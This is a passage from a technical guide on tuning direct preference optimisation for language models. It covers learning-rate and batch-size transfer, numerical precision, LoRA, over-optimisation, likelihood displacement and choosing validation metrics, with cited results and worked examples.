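Mahadik and colleagues also tested whether the best configuration on Dolci-Instruct-DPO worked on UltraFeedback. They kept the same SFT models and benchmarks and compared the nine shared configurations on the overall score. Rates in the table are in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Model | Best on Dolci (rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback (rate, β) | Regret of the Dolci choice on UltraFeedback | Regret of the UltraFeedback choice on Dolci |
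|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best configuration on either dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. A regret of 1 shows that the ranking from one dataset was no use for choosing a configuration on the other. It does not show how much quality was lost, because the difference in scores could be large or small.

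The length of the run may explain much of the change in the best rate. UltraFeedback has fewer pairs than Dolci, so an epoch took 469 steps instead of 2,031, and at the same peak rate a parameter could move less than a quarter as far. The 8-billion-parameter winner on UltraFeedback had a peak rate four times that of the winner on Dolci, which almost exactly made up for the shorter run. The peak rate multiplied by the number of steps was 0.0019 on UltraFeedback and 0.0020 on Dolci.

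This match could be a coincidence, since the grid was coarse and 4 × 10⁻⁶ was the highest shared rate. The number of steps also does not explain why the best β rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Running DPO on 60,000 randomly chosen Dolci pairs would help separate the effect of the dataset's content from that of its size. Until someone does that, a developer who moves to a much smaller dataset should include higher rates in the search.

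### Why published rates and findings differ

The Olmo 3 instruction model is a useful comparison because, like the Qwen3 models, it was trained on Dolci-Instruct-DPO for one epoch with batches of 128 pairs. Ettinger and colleagues settled on a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for their 7-billion-parameter model, which is also the best overall rate for Qwen3 8B. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a strict replication because they used the length-normalised loss with a β of 5.

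Their reasoning model of the same size needed a rate of only 8 × 10⁻⁸, less than a tenth as high. It trained on 150,000 pairs instead of 260,000, and the shorter run should have favoured a higher rate. The two models also differed in their SFT data and response length, so we can't isolate the cause. The reasoning model may have needed a lower rate because it writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so small changes in token probabilities have more chances to spoil a response.

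Other tuned rates for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters mostly fall between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Meng and colleagues call the learning rate the most critical hyperparameter for preference optimisation, and recommend trying 3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for SimPO. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70-billion-parameter one. They found that either rate could be better, depending on the data mixture, but both beat a lower rate.

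The best learning rate also depends on the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports separate searches for three models and four losses. The selected DPO rate was 10⁻⁷ for Mistral 7B Instruct and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 7B. The rate selected for the paper's normalised version of DPO was about three times as high for every model. Comparing the two losses at the same rate would therefore have put one at a disadvantage.

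By contrast, Feng and Yang (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* that the learning rate made little difference. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. At a β of 0.2, accuracy was 89.75% with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 89.61% with 2 × 10⁻⁵. They ran each setting once, and the difference is about the size of the sampling error on their 40,430 development questions.

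The task probably explains most of the contrast with the Qwen3 results. The model only had to choose between two labels, so a high learning rate could not make it write repetitive or incoherent text. The supervised loss for this task is −log σ(d), where d is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Feng and Yang's version of DPO had no reference model, so its loss was −log σ(βd), which is the supervised loss with d scaled by β. They applied it to a model that had already learned the task and scored 89.87%.

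The experiment also covered only a fourfold range of learning rates. It shows that DPO can tolerate that range on a simple classification task, but it gives little evidence of what happens with a chat model that has to write whole responses.

For full training of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter chat model, a reasonable first search covers learning rates of 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, each with several values of β. If the best result is at either end, the developer should extend the range.

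### Batch size

A published learning rate applies to a particular batch size. Averaging the gradient over more pairs makes it less noisy, so larger batches usually tolerate a higher rate. Larger batches also mean fewer steps per epoch, so doubling the batch size with the same rate and dataset halves the distance each parameter can move in an epoch. A common rule of thumb for Adam is to multiply the rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size changed, but the result is only a starting point for a new search.

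The batch size can change by accident when someone runs a published script on different hardware. It equals the number of pairs each GPU processes at once, times the number of GPUs, times the number of gradient accumulation steps (the rounds of gradients the software adds up before each update). Mahadik and colleagues used one pair per GPU, 8 GPUs and 16 accumulation steps for a batch of 128. On UltraFeedback they had 4 GPUs, so they doubled the accumulation steps to 32. Otherwise, the batch would have shrunk to 64 and the number of updates would have doubled.

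For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, Lambert and colleagues raised the batch size and lowered the learning rate, following common practice in supervised fine-tuning. Both changes reduce how far the weights move over an epoch, so copying only one gives a different training run.

### Numerical precision

A low learning rate can also make updates too small to change the stored weights. Many developers store model weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that saves memory but has only two to three significant decimal digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Rounding to the nearest value discards any update smaller than half that gap, or 0.00006, which is 60 times a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The lost updates do not build up, because each step starts from the rounded weight.

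The usual solution is to keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision (FP32) and apply the updates to it. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) found that the best rate was lower with a master copy than with direct BF16 updates, especially for DPO. In an SFT experiment on a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model, the paper's method selected 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ with the master copy and 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ without it, a factor of eight apart. Both models solved 64.0% of the problems on HumanEval. A developer who copied Olmo 3's rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ into a run with direct BF16 updates would probably see almost no learning.

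Precision might have contributed to the reversal between small and large Qwen3 models. On Dolci, Mahadik and colleagues trained the three largest models with ZeRO-3, which splits a model across GPUs and normally keeps an FP32 master copy of the weights. They trained the two smallest without it. If the runs without ZeRO-3 applied updates directly to BF16 weights, rounding would have favoured higher learning rates for the models that did better with them. This explanation is untested, and it can't account for the change between datasets at 8 and 14 billion parameters, where both sets of runs used ZeRO-3.

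Chen and colleagues also propose a way to find the rate that takes less compute. They search for the best rate while training only the last of the similar blocks stacked in a language model. To train all *k* blocks, they divide that rate by *k* with an FP32 master copy, or by √*k* with direct BF16 updates. For a model with 32 blocks, the divisor is 32 or about 5.7. The rules roughly matched the results of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

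In their main DPO results, the best rate is the one with the lowest final training loss, which can differ from the rate that produces the best responses. For DPO, the method is therefore better for finding the region to search than for choosing the final rate. They also leave open whether a similar shortcut works for batch size.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the model's weight matrices and training a small addition to each one. The new matrix is

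W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

W₀ is the frozen matrix, and B and A are two much smaller matrices that training adjusts. The rank r sets their size, and the developer chooses the constant α. In full training, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ changes each entry of W by about 10⁻⁶ per step. With LoRA, the same rate changes the entries of B and A, and the resulting change in W also depends on α/r and the current values of B and A, so learning rates for LoRA and full training are not interchangeable.

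Feng and Yang used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for supervised training with LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full training. They kept the LoRA learning rate and an α of 16 fixed while they varied the rank. Accuracy after three epochs was 85.67% at rank 4, 86.34% at rank 8 and 85.15% at rank 16. They suggest that the larger adapter had not yet made use of its extra parameters. However, the ratio of α to rank also fell from 4 to 1 as the rank increased, which may have slowed training at rank 16. A separate learning rate search at each rank would help distinguish these explanations.

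The best LoRA learning rate also depends on the starting values of B and A. One normally starts at zero, so that the model is unchanged before training, and the other starts with random values. In an SFT experiment, Chen and colleagues found that LoRA and full training of the last block had the same best rate when A started at zero. Common LoRA software starts B at zero instead. With that choice and FP32 adapters, the best LoRA rate fell with the square root of the number of trained blocks, whereas in full training it fell in proportion to the number of blocks. A published LoRA rate is therefore hard to reuse without knowing the rank, α and starting values used with it.

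## Deciding how long to train

Most developers run preference optimisation for one epoch, largely because earlier projects did. This is convenient, but often not the best stopping point. In many DPO runs, the win rate rises and then falls while the training loss is still improving, a pattern known as over-optimisation. The win rate can peak well before the end of the first epoch.

### What changes during a run

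Margins grow for most of a DPO run because larger margins lower the loss, and the KL divergence grows with them. In a 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues found that the divergence rose almost continuously, even after the win rate had started to fall.

Responses also tend to get longer. In most preference datasets the chosen response is usually the longer one, and length is an easy feature to learn. When Ettinger and colleagues paired a large model's responses with a small model's for Olmo 3, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs. For chat prompts, they kept only pairs in which the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but the model was better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

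Controlling length does not prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell.

The fourth change is less intuitive. The chosen responses often become less likely during training, along with the rejected ones.

### Why chosen responses become less likely

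Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of chosen responses also fell on held-out pairs. More training rarely reverses the fall. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch became even less likely in each of the next three.

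We should expect some of this fall in the chosen responses' probability. Supervised fine-tuning has usually trained the reference model on responses much like the chosen ones. If the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, the average of log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x) is roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), where the two models are in the reverse of their usual order. This divergence is zero only when the models match, so any change from the reference model lowers the average. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this average, they again saw win rates rise with a moderate drop in the chosen responses' probability and decline only with a larger one.

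The lost probability must move to other outputs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute much of this shift to what they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers one token's probability, the gradient raises the logit, or raw score, of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

Suppose the model gives the most likely next word a probability of 90%, a sensible alternative 9% and the rejected word 1%. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits, meant only to lower the rejected word's probability, raises the most likely word to 95.6% and reduces the alternative to 4.3%. The alternative loses more than half its probability, although the update was aimed at a different word. If the rejected word had started at 30%, with the same ratio between the other two, the alternative would have lost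 only a quarter of its probability.

The effect is therefore strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely. Rejected responses are often unlikely when another model wrote the pairs, and training makes them even less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why the probability of chosen responses keeps falling late in a DPO run. The fading factor σ(−βΔ) counteracts the effect by shrinking the updates on pairs with large margins, but the factor falls slowly when β is small.

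Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs each. During training, the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated text all became less likely. Over eight epochs, however, the log-probability of the model's most likely token, summed over the positions of the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63. A model that concentrates this much probability on its top tokens can start repeating phrases.

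Squeezing can't be the whole explanation. If the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens, both pushes act on the same set of logits and their effects on all other tokens cancel. Yet Razin and colleagues saw the probability of the chosen response fall sharply in this case, when they trained three models on one prompt at a time with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, while "Yes" became much more likely.

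Their explanation is that training also moves the model's internal representation of the prompt, which every logit depends on. Each token's logit is the inner product of that token's vector with this representation. Training moves the representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points that way.

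A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can make the opposite of the chosen answer more likely. Let the chosen answer "No" be (−1, 1), the rejected answer "Never" be (−2, 0) and "Yes" be (1, 1). Because "Never" is the more emphatic denial, the direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 1), which points towards "Yes". A step of (1, 1) raises the logit of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. The margin Δ between "No" and "Never" therefore grows by 2, which lowers the loss. But if the probabilities were 80% for "No" and 10% for each of the others, they become about 52% for "No", 48% for "Yes" and 1% for "Never".

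For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. In one experiment, DPO was run separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken at five points between the lowest and highest scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses' log-probability fell, while in the low-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which compares the wording directly, did not predict the fall. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also suggests that updating the model on one response affects other responses with similar meanings.

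The fall does no harm if the probability moves to other good responses, but it does if the probability moves to bad ones. Razin and colleagues also found a harmful case when they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Making one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, and some of the probability moved to responses that complied, so the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised refusals less.

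That supervised term can nearly stop the fall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines it with length-normalised DPO and defines the reward as the log-probability relative to the reference model, multiplied by β. The chosen responses' reward stayed between −0.07 and 0.05, while the rejected responses' reward fell to −14.2, so almost all of the margin came from making rejected responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland instead propose including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so that they are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the standard one before DPO, 69% after four epochs and 67% after six. With Claude as judge, it won 47%, 60% and 54%.

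A fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses is not enough reason on its own to stop training. The fall can begin while the win rate is still rising, and preventing it does not guarantee a better model. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a higher probability for chosen responses did not consistently improve the quality of the model's own responses. A higher probability was associated with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower one was associated with more varied output and better results on new prompts.

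### How the win rate changes with KL divergence

In the founding study of over-optimisation in DPO, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They compared three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. The SLiC loss, max(0, 1 − βΔ), reaches zero once Δ is 1/β. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, for a total of 63 configurations. Each run lasted one epoch, about 720 steps. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries written by people.

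With all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. In the runs with a small β, the win rate usually peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, after at most about 23,000 pairs. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones and began to get worse almost immediately. Models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with the other two losses, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation.

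The location of any individual peak is uncertain. A win rate on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, and each run had only a few checkpoints, so the best one may have scored highest by chance. The overall pattern is much more certain because it recurred across losses and model sizes. It was not visible in the training loss or the share of pairs ranked correctly, as the next section discusses.

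To describe the pattern, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted in 2023 to reinforcement learning against a reward model:

R(d) = d · (α − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and reference models, and α and b are constants fitted to the data. This α is unrelated to the one in LoRA. For small changes to a model, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. R is zero when d is zero, so it is best read as the gain over the starting model.

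The term αd is the benefit of moving away from the reference model, and b · d · log d is a cost that eventually grows faster. Setting the derivative, α − b − b · log d, to zero gives the best distance:

d* = exp( α/b − 1 )

The best gain, reached at distance d*, is b · d*. At any distance d, the gain is u(1 − log u) times the best gain, where u = d/d*, so the curve has the same shape whatever the constants are.

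| Distance, relative to the best | KL divergence, relative to the best | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | 0% |

On this curve, stopping at half the best distance loses 15% of the gain, while going to twice the best distance loses 39%. So when the peak is uncertain, stopping a little early is safer.

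The part of the curve beyond the peak is less reliable. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. With a quadratic in d that starts at zero, the entire gain would be lost at twice the best distance, compared with 39% of it under the formula. The constants also depend on the model and the data, so a developer can't use a published curve to choose a target KL divergence for a new run.

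In reinforcement learning, the usual explanation for the fall is that the model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. DPO has no reward model to exploit, so over-optimisation is more surprising there. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to how little the loss constrains the model outside the training pairs. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and two people disagree about which is better, so each response is preferred in one pair. The loss is lowest when the trained model also gives them equal probability. It can do this by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving both almost none and putting the rest on a third response that nobody has rated.

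### Whether newer models behave the same way

Later work confirms that longer training can make a model worse, but performance peaks at very different points. Rafailov and colleagues themselves found the same relation between win rate and KL divergence for Gemma 2 2B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

Shi and colleagues trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC. They tried six values of the main hyperparameter for each loss. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' responses with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 433 prompts. On UltraFeedback, some of the 7-billion-parameter runs with DPO and IPO got worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the epoch. These runs had the largest gaps between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses.

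For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs and trained for one epoch each time. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was still rising when the other two began to drop. Because no single amount was best for every task, they included dataset size in their DPO search.

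| Study | Batch size | Pairs seen at the turning point | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, small β | 128 | up to 23,000 | up to 180 |
| Shi and colleagues, DPO and IPO | 32 | about 32,000 | about 1,000 |
| Ettinger and colleagues, AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic | 128 | 75,000 to 100,000 | about 600 to 800 |

The learning rates, losses and tasks all differed, so these numbers don't support a general rule. The turning point changed even within one project. Ettinger and colleagues measured it on one type of pair, but their final instruction model used about 260,000 pairs from several sources.

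Adding pairs gives the model more varied data but also means it takes more steps, and the Olmo 3 result doesn't separate the two effects. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) suggests that a small number of good pairs can provide much of the benefit. DPO on subsets of 5,000 pairs, chosen for the largest differences in reasoning quality, did about as well as DPO on all 16,500. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy was 60% with the full set and within 0.65 points of that with the subsets, so the extra pairs neither helped nor hurt much.

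The choice of method can move or remove the peak. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) trained models to summarise for two epochs, with three seeds per setting. Its variant of DPO reweights the fixed pairs to better approximate text the current model would write. With a small β, this variant reached a higher win rate than the other methods at a much lower KL divergence, and showed no over-optimisation over the two epochs. A reward model judged the summaries, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with human judges.

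Reinforcement learning can continue for much longer when programs check the answers. Ettinger and colleagues first stopped this stage at 750 steps for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They later extended it to 2,300 steps, and performance had still not fully levelled off. But a checkable reward can be too narrow. When they trained only on instructions that a program can verify, higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores. They avoided this trade-off by mixing in chat prompts, whose rewards came from a judge model.

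### Checkpoints from the middle of a run

Suppose a DPO run of 2,000 steps raises the learning rate to its peak over the first 200 steps and then lowers it linearly to zero. The checkpoint at step 500 has the highest win rate. A run planned for 500 steps would produce a different model, because its learning rate would fall to zero by step 500. A developer therefore can't conclude from this checkpoint that a 500-step run would have been enough.

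| | Step 500 of a 2,000-step run | End of a 500-step run | End of a 750-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs seen, in batches of 128 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 |
| Learning rate at that step | 83% of peak | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of learning rates so far | 375 × peak | 250 × peak | 375 × peak |

Judging by the sum of the learning rates, the mid-run checkpoint may have moved 1.5 times as far as the model from the 500-step run. Its most recent updates were also large, so the last few batches affected it unusually strongly. Lowering the rate towards zero lets the random effects of individual batches average out.

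The falling learning rate also complicates comparisons between checkpoints of the same run. Later checkpoints benefit from the lower rate, which can hide over-optimisation or make a model appear to be learning from new pairs when the lower rate alone has improved it. Shi and colleagues lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of each run, and some of their runs still got worse, so the decay does not always hide over-optimisation.

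Rafailov and colleagues describe a learning-rate warm-up of 150 steps and no decay. If the rate stayed constant after the warm-up, their mid-run checkpoints are close to what shorter runs would have produced, and the early peak reflects the length of training. The peak came a quarter of the way through the epoch, after only 180 steps, most of them warm-up. By then, the learning rates summed to about a sixth of the run's total. But later steps move the model further at a constant rate than at a decaying one, so the decline after the peak may have been steeper than most developers would see. The Olmo 3 experiments avoid the problem of mid-run checkpoints by using a separate one-epoch run for each dataset size.

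The developer can keep a promising mid-run checkpoint as a candidate, but has to train a shorter run to find out whether it would do better. In this example, it makes sense to try a 500-step run, which matches the checkpoint's number of pairs, and a 750-step run, which matches its sum of learning rates. Each should have its own warm-up and decay and use the pairs in the same order as the original run. Together they take 1,250 steps, less than the original 2,000.

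A test that needs less compute is to resume from the checkpoint at step 500, with Adam's saved averages, and lower the learning rate to zero over another 100 steps. This adds only about 42 to the sum of 375, so the model moves little further but gets the benefit of the decay. If the resulting model has a clearly higher win rate than the checkpoint, the high learning rate was making the checkpoint perform worse.

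The developer should compare the new models with the original step-500 checkpoint on new validation prompts, because that checkpoint was selected using the old ones and a comparison on them would be biased in its favour. The developer should also check that any gain from the shorter run holds up with a second or third seed. The section on running the search gives a rule for picking the final step.

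### Warning signs that need no judge

Generating and judging responses at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so it helps to have less demanding ways to tell when quality may be falling. Shi and colleagues propose two, both based on the ten most likely next tokens at each position. Neither requires new preference labels or a judge.

One is the entropy of those ten tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

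While chosen responses are becoming less likely, rising entropy means that the probabilities of other tokens are approaching those of the chosen tokens. If the entropy then starts to fall, the other tokens have probably become more likely than the chosen ones.

Because of this reversal, a single entropy reading is not enough to tell how far training has gone. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the one from the chosen response starts with a probability of 90%. The entropy is 0.47 bits. It rises to 1 bit when both tokens reach 50%, then returns to 0.47 if training continues until the chosen token has 10% and the alternative 90%. The developer therefore needs to track entropy over time, together with the log-probability of the chosen responses.

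The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten tokens. This means the model is spreading probability over many unlikely tokens, and it may begin to produce random words or switch languages. Even a small fall matters in a long response. If the total drops from 99% to 97%, a 200-token response sampled without restrictions will contain about six tokens from outside the top ten on average, up from two. Many applications never sample such unlikely tokens, so their users would not see this problem, though it could still be measured.

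The two signs indicate different failures. Squeezing concentrates probability on a few of the most likely options, so it lowers the entropy among the top ten without reducing their total probability. A model that is becoming more random can lose top-ten probability without any fall in that entropy.

Shi and colleagues report that both signs strongly predicted declining performance under different forms of regularisation. They tested two models from the same family and used a reward model as judge, so a developer using another model should check the signs against judged win rates in at least one run. Falling entropy can also be harmless, because a model that has learned to answer a factual question correctly should be more certain of the next word.

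The KL divergence and the average response length also take little compute to track. Neither has a fixed danger level, but a sudden jump in either is a good reason to read some responses. A developer can compute all four measures every 50 or 100 steps on a few hundred validation prompts, and save checkpoints more often once one of them changes direction. The judge then has to evaluate only the checkpoints around that point, plus a few from earlier and later in the run in case the best checkpoint is elsewhere.

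## Choosing what to measure on the validation split

A validation split helps only if the score computed on it rises when the model improves. Developers commonly use five scores. The least familiar, pair accuracy, is the share of held-out preference pairs with a positive margin Δ.

| Score | Work for each checkpoint | What it detects | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on held-out pairs | Log-probabilities of existing responses | Memorised training pairs, a broken run | Changes with β and does not cover the model's own responses |
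| Pair accuracy | The same | Whether training has picked up the preferences in the data | Does not cover the model's own responses |
| Reward-model score | One new response per prompt, scored once | Better or worse responses, as far as the reward model can tell | Errors grow as the model moves away from the reward model's training data |
| Judged win rate | One new response per prompt, with one or two verdicts | Which of two responses a reader would probably prefer | Judges favour long responses and have tastes of their own |
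| Fixed-answer benchmarks | Short answers, or log-probabilities of the options | Loss of a particular skill | Say little about the quality of longer writing |

For a chat model, the judged win rate is usually the best main score, with fixed-answer benchmarks as a check on skills. Many training scripts log the DPO loss automatically, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model.

### Why a lower DPO loss can mean a worse model

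The loss for a pair depends only on βΔ, so a model with a margin of 50 at β = 0.01 has the same loss (0.47) as a model with a margin of 25 at β = 0.02, although the first has changed twice as much by this measure.

Kruzhilov compared two runs of Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, one with a β of 0.01 and the other with a β of 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical throughout, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points. A similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3 differed about tenfold in KL divergence.

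Ranking runs by validation loss can put them in the wrong order, because at a very small β the loss stays close to log 2. In one set of Kruzhilov's runs, the model trained at β = 0.015 had the lowest validation loss, although it had learned less than the models trained at a smaller β.

A developer can put the losses on a common scale by subtracting log 2 and dividing by β:

( −log σ(βΔ) − log 2 ) / β

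This starts at zero for every β and falls as the margin grows. In the example above, it is about −22 for the model with a margin of 50 and −11 for the other. Kruzhilov also compares runs by recomputing every model's loss with β set to 1. Both corrections show which model has moved further on the held-out pairs, but not whether the movement was an improvement.

That problem remains because the loss scores responses from the dataset, and the trained model may write something else. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes a case with three possible responses to one prompt. People prefer A to B and strongly prefer both to C, but the preference data contain only A and B. The table gives illustrative numbers for this case, with β = 0.1 and a judge who always prefers A to B and B to C. The win rate is against the reference model, and ties count as half.

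| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 50% |
| First trained model | 89.4% | 0.6% | 10% | 0.47 | 70% |
| Second trained model | 30% | 0.2% | 69.8% | 0.47 | 27% |

Both trained models make A 150 times as likely as B, so they have the same margin and the same loss. Training moved probability from B to A in the first model, but from both A and B to C in the second, so the second model's loss improved while its win rate fell by almost half. Held-out pairs of the same kind would not reveal the difference, because C would not appear in them either. This is a practical concern because the probability of chosen responses can fall during training, as the previous section describes.

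Collecting pairs from the model as it trains would bring C into the data, but a model with a lower loss could still have a lower win rate. Zhang and Ranganath show this with another three-response example, in which the pairs come from the current model and the reference model and the true preference probabilities are known. One model has a loss of 0.59 and a win rate of 69%. The other has a higher loss, 0.64, but a win rate of 70% and a slightly smaller KL divergence, so it is better on both measures in the original objective.

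The higher loss comes from overconfidence. In this example, people prefer B to C only 60% of the time, but the second model's margin implies 97%. The first model's margin implies about 15%, which is the wrong order, yet its loss on that pair is 1.22, compared with 1.44 for the second model, which has the order right. A win rate depends only on which responses the model produces and how people compare them, so this kind of overconfidence does not lower it.

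Validation loss is a much better guide for a classifier than for a chat model. If A and B were the only possible outputs, any probability taken from B would go to A, and a margin of 5 would put 99% of the probability on A. The small GPT-2 models that Feng and Yang trained to choose between two labels are close to this case. The loss can still penalise a confident classifier too heavily, but it covers every output the model can give. A chat model has an enormous number of possible responses, and each preference pair covers only two of them.

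### What loss and pair accuracy predicted in real runs

Mahadik and colleagues computed each configuration's final loss on 1,300 pairs held out from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, then measured the regret of choosing the configuration with the lowest loss. Averaged over the five Qwen3 sizes, the regret was 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the benchmarks without a judge and 0.53 overall. Picking at random would give an expected regret of 0.5 if the scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst, so choosing by loss was no better than guessing.

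Mixing different values of β explains only part of this. When Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates separately at each β, the rank correlation between a lower loss and a better overall score was −0.67 for the smallest model, 0.67 for the largest, and between 0.05 and 0.33 for the models in between. Each comparison involved only a few learning rates, so the individual figures are imprecise. Still, a developer cannot predict from them whether the loss will be helpful for a new model.

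An earlier experiment by the same group gave more favourable results for validation loss. For each model size, a search algorithm proposed 20 configurations one after another, aiming for the lowest loss. The configuration with the lowest loss had a mean regret of 0.16 on the benchmarks without a judge and 0.39 on the chat benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it ranked first of 19 on the benchmarks without a judge and 16th on the chat benchmarks.

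These searches covered β values up to 1 and learning rates well above those in the main grid. A wider range probably includes worse failures, which stretch the scale and make the regret of any reasonable choice look small. The SFT models also differed from those in the main experiments. The result suggests that loss can help discard bad settings in a wide search, at least when the goal is to preserve skills, but it does not support using loss to choose a chat model.

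Unlike the loss, pair accuracy can be compared across values of β, because multiplying all the margins by a positive β doesn't change their signs. Training software usually reports how often Δ is positive, which compares the model with the reference model. Some papers use a similar name for how often the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The two measures can differ widely, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B.

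Pair accuracy predicted quality no more reliably. In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against pair accuracy and against loss, and found little or no relation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relation between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models did better on both, and there was no visible relation among models of the same size. Liu and colleagues' Mistral results, described earlier, are consistent with this.

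Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates at the same β. For the two smallest models, ranking the learning rates by accuracy on the training pairs gave almost the same order as ranking them by overall score, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00. For the three larger models, the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. The models developers intend to release are usually larger ones, so the good results at small sizes are of limited use.

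Both measures are still worth logging. Accuracy that stays near 50% suggests that the model is learning nothing or that the data loader has mixed up chosen and rejected responses. If the loss falls on training pairs but rises on held-out pairs at the same β, the model is probably memorising. Neither sign shows which of two healthy runs is better.

### Whether win rate can be monitored during training

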